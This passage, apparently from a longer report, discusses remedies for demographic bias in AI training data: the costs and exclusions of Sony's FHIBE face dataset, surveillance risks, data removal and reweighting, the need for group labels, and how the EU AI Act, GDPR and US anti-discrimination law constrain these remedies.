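Collecting the images cost about $308,500, or $30 each. Quality checks, legal services and a data platform added about $450,000, bringing the total to roughly $74 an image. Neither figure includes the work of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers on the project. Even at $30 each, a collection the size of IBM's would cost about $30 million.

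The safeguards also excluded people. Sony did not accept residents of California, Illinois, Texas or Washington, where more than a quarter of Americans live, probably because those states have laws covering biometric data. All the project's materials were in English, and subjects had to pass a short English test. Sony aimed for roughly equal numbers in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry, but older people and people with lighter skin remained underrepresented. A developer who follows this procedure to add data for one group may therefore underrepresent others, particularly people who speak little English.

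### Better recognition and more surveillance

Even if people consent to being photographed, software that recognises their group more accurately could be used against that group. In an NBC News article reposted on The NewsTalkers as *Facial recognition's 'dirty little secret'*, experts and advocates worried that people's own faces could help build systems for watching them, and that police could use such systems to profile minorities. The Essex trial gives some support to this concern, because police cameras there recognised Black participants more often.

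Poor recognition also does harm. At the false-match rates from the British tests of police database searches, searching for 10,000 Asian people not in the database would produce about 400 false matches, compared with 4 for 10,000 white people. Police can still search for members of a group left out of the training data, and the omission may expose more of them to mistaken suspicion.

Police may also search more often if the error rate falls. If they ran a hundred times as many searches at the lower rate, the number of false matches would return to 400, and they would also correctly identify many more people. Whether the group is better off would then depend on who is on the watchlist and what limits apply to the searches. A developer can't change either by adjusting the training data.

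This objection applies to any remedy that works, since reweighting existing photographs could make a group easier to track just as collecting new ones could. It concerns particular uses of a model, whereas the complaints against IBM and Google concerned how they obtained the data. A hospital that improves its X-ray model for group B has to justify how it obtained the images, but nobody could use the improved model to follow patients around a city.

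Sony's contract terms forbid using FHIBE to test law-enforcement tools, emotion recognition and several other applications. The ban respects what subjects agreed to, but it also means nobody can use these images to check whether a police system makes more errors on one group than on others. Such a check needs other volunteers, like the 188 actors in Essex.

### What removal costs the people in the data

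Removing or reweighting records doesn't require data from new people. Removal could also reduce the amount of personal data that developers hold, and the good results with 3% of CelebA weaken the case for keeping the other 97%. But developers may still store the records they leave out of training. D3M trains many models on the data before choosing what to discard, so it protects privacy only if the developer then deletes the discarded records.

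Removing records to balance the groups can also eliminate rare cases from the larger group. Suppose 18 of group A's 9,000 patients have an unusual complication. If the developer keeps 1,000 of A's records at random, on average about two of the 18 will remain, and there is a 12% chance that none will. The same calculation applies if the 18 are members of a small community that nobody recorded as a separate group. Targeted removal keeps more of A's records, but it can discard a rare case if the validation set contains no similar one.

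People who contributed data may object to its removal. Sony balanced its FHIBE dataset partly by discarding images. When a group had more images than the project needed, Sony chose which to keep at random, as Hutiri and Hoag report. The subjects were paid for their time, and the discarded images came from groups that were already well represented. A patient who shared records of a rare disease to help others get a better diagnosis would have a stronger complaint if a developer removed the records, because the developer would have taken private information without using it for that purpose.

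A data set can also become unbalanced when people withdraw consent. If people in group B have more reason to distrust the developer and withdraw more often, B's share of the data will fall. A developer who honours withdrawals should therefore measure each group's error rate again before retraining on the remaining data.

### Who has to reveal their group

Developers cannot tell whether a remedy has helped group B unless they know which test records belong to B. Most remedies also need group labels during training. The table shows what each remedy requires in its usual form.

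| Remedy | New people | Records that need group labels |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing by removal | None | All training and test records |
| Targeted removal with D3M | None | Validation and test records |
| Collecting examples | Members of group B | New records and test records |
| Reweighting by group | None | All training and test records |
| Synthetic data by group | None, unless the generator uses outside data | The generator's training records and the test records |

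Targeted removal has an advantage here because it needs fewer group labels. With 10,000 training records and 1,000 validation records, balancing requires group labels for all the training records, while D3M, a targeted removal method, requires them only for the validation records. The variant of D3M that identifies groups automatically doesn't need those labels either, though the developer still needs group labels for testing.

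The labels used to train a synthetic data generator are as sensitive as those used to train a model directly. Adding privacy noise can protect the people the labels describe, but it reduces accuracy, often most for small groups.

FHIBE's subjects chose their own labels and could decline to give their pronouns or to say whether they had a disability. Sony publishes disability, pregnancy and several other details only as totals. This protects the subjects but prevents outsiders from testing, for example, whether a model makes more errors on disabled subjects than on others.

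### European law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act sets data requirements for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, lending, welfare and medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 10*, as currently worded, requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also have statistical properties suited to the people the system will be used on and take account of where and in what setting it will be used. Developers must look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, take measures against them, and identify gaps in the data.

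These rules do not prescribe a remedy or require groups of equal size. A data set can be representative even if B supplies only a tenth of it, provided that is enough for the system's purpose. Discarding 8,000 of A's records could be lawful as a measure against bias, but the developer would have to show that the remaining 1,000 still represent A adequately. The requirement on errors also covers wrong labels, so collecting thousands of B's records with biased labels would not be enough.

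Checking for bias against an ethnic group usually requires recording people's ethnicity. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts ethnicity in a special category of data, along with health, religion and sexual orientation, and generally forbids processing it unless a specific exception applies. Age and sex are not in that category, so the ordinary rules for personal data apply when a developer compares men with women, or patients over 55 with younger ones.

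Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally contained an exception for correcting bias, but only for providers of high-risk systems, broadly the companies that develop them. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that paragraph with a wider exception in a new Article 4a. The new exception also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and the providers and users of other AI systems and models. A hospital that has bought a diagnostic model can now rely on it to check for ethnic differences among its own patients.

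Article 4a allows the processing only where it is strictly necessary, and only if all of these conditions hold:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively.
- Technical limits restrict reuse of the data, and strong security measures protect them, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, with confidentiality duties and a record of that access.
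- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The developer deletes the data once the bias is corrected or their retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The developer records why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not do.

The European data protection authorities had pressed for the strict standard in a joint opinion in January 2026, as National Law Review reported.

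The text does not explicitly require a developer to try synthetic data first, but a developer who has not tested it may struggle to explain why it would fail. The explanation is fairly easy when the data is for measuring error rates, because a generator that misrepresents B will also produce a misleading test. Synthetic data may also still require sensitive data, because a generator usually has to learn from real patients with ethnicity labels before it can produce patients of a given ethnicity. Anonymised records might be enough for a simple table, but a face is hard to anonymise without removing what the model needs.

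The conditions in Article 4a suit reweighting better than adding data. Reweighting needs ethnicity labels only until training ends, so a developer can delete them afterwards. New records for group B are useful for longer, since the next version of the model will need them too, but the deletion rule appears to prevent a developer from keeping any sensitive data in them. Deletion also makes later checks harder. Amsterdam's welfare model, for example, showed a new bias in its live pilot after the city had reweighted by nationality. A developer in the same position who had deleted ethnicity labels would have to gather them again.

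The ban on sharing would also stop two hospitals from using this exception to pool data on their patients' ethnicity. They would need another legal basis, such as each patient's explicit consent.

The exception already lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to correct bias, more than a year before Article 10 requires them to look for it. The European Union postponed the high-risk requirements, including Article 10, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and welfare, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Other laws against discrimination apply in the meantime.

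A separate proposal would amend the GDPR. Under the position EU governments agreed on 21 October 2026, developers could rely on a "legitimate interest" to train AI on personal data without consent, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the governments would keep the existing definition of personal data. The proposal is not yet law, and the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. The change would give developers a firmer basis for using photographs of Europeans without asking them, but recording those people's ethnicity would still require a separate exception.

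### American law on selecting by group

American anti-discrimination law can restrict remedies for bias as well as bias itself. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to adjust hiring-test scores or use different cut-offs because of race or sex. An employer who gave group B its own cut-off to compensate for biased labels could break the law, even if the model then made fewer errors on B.

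Changing the training data is easier to defend, because every applicant then faces the same model and the same cut-off. But a developer who discards or reweights records by race has still used race to shape the result, and the law on this is less settled. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had thrown out a firefighters' promotion exam after white candidates outscored minority candidates. The Supreme Court ruled against the city because it lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for discrimination. The Court also accepted that employers may consider how to make a test fair to all races before anyone takes it.

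Balancing the data before a hiring model scores anyone resembles designing a fair test. Retraining the model and replacing scores that applicants have already received is closer to what New Haven did. An employer who tests for group errors before using a model is therefore legally safer than one who waits for complaints.

Federal rules generally forbid lenders from asking applicants about race or sex, with exceptions such as mortgages, so a lender may not have the group labels it needs to balance or reweight its data or to test its model for unfairness.

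In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against practices that have unequal effects without discriminatory intent. Workers can still sue over such effects under Title VII, and the order did not change the limits on using race or sex.
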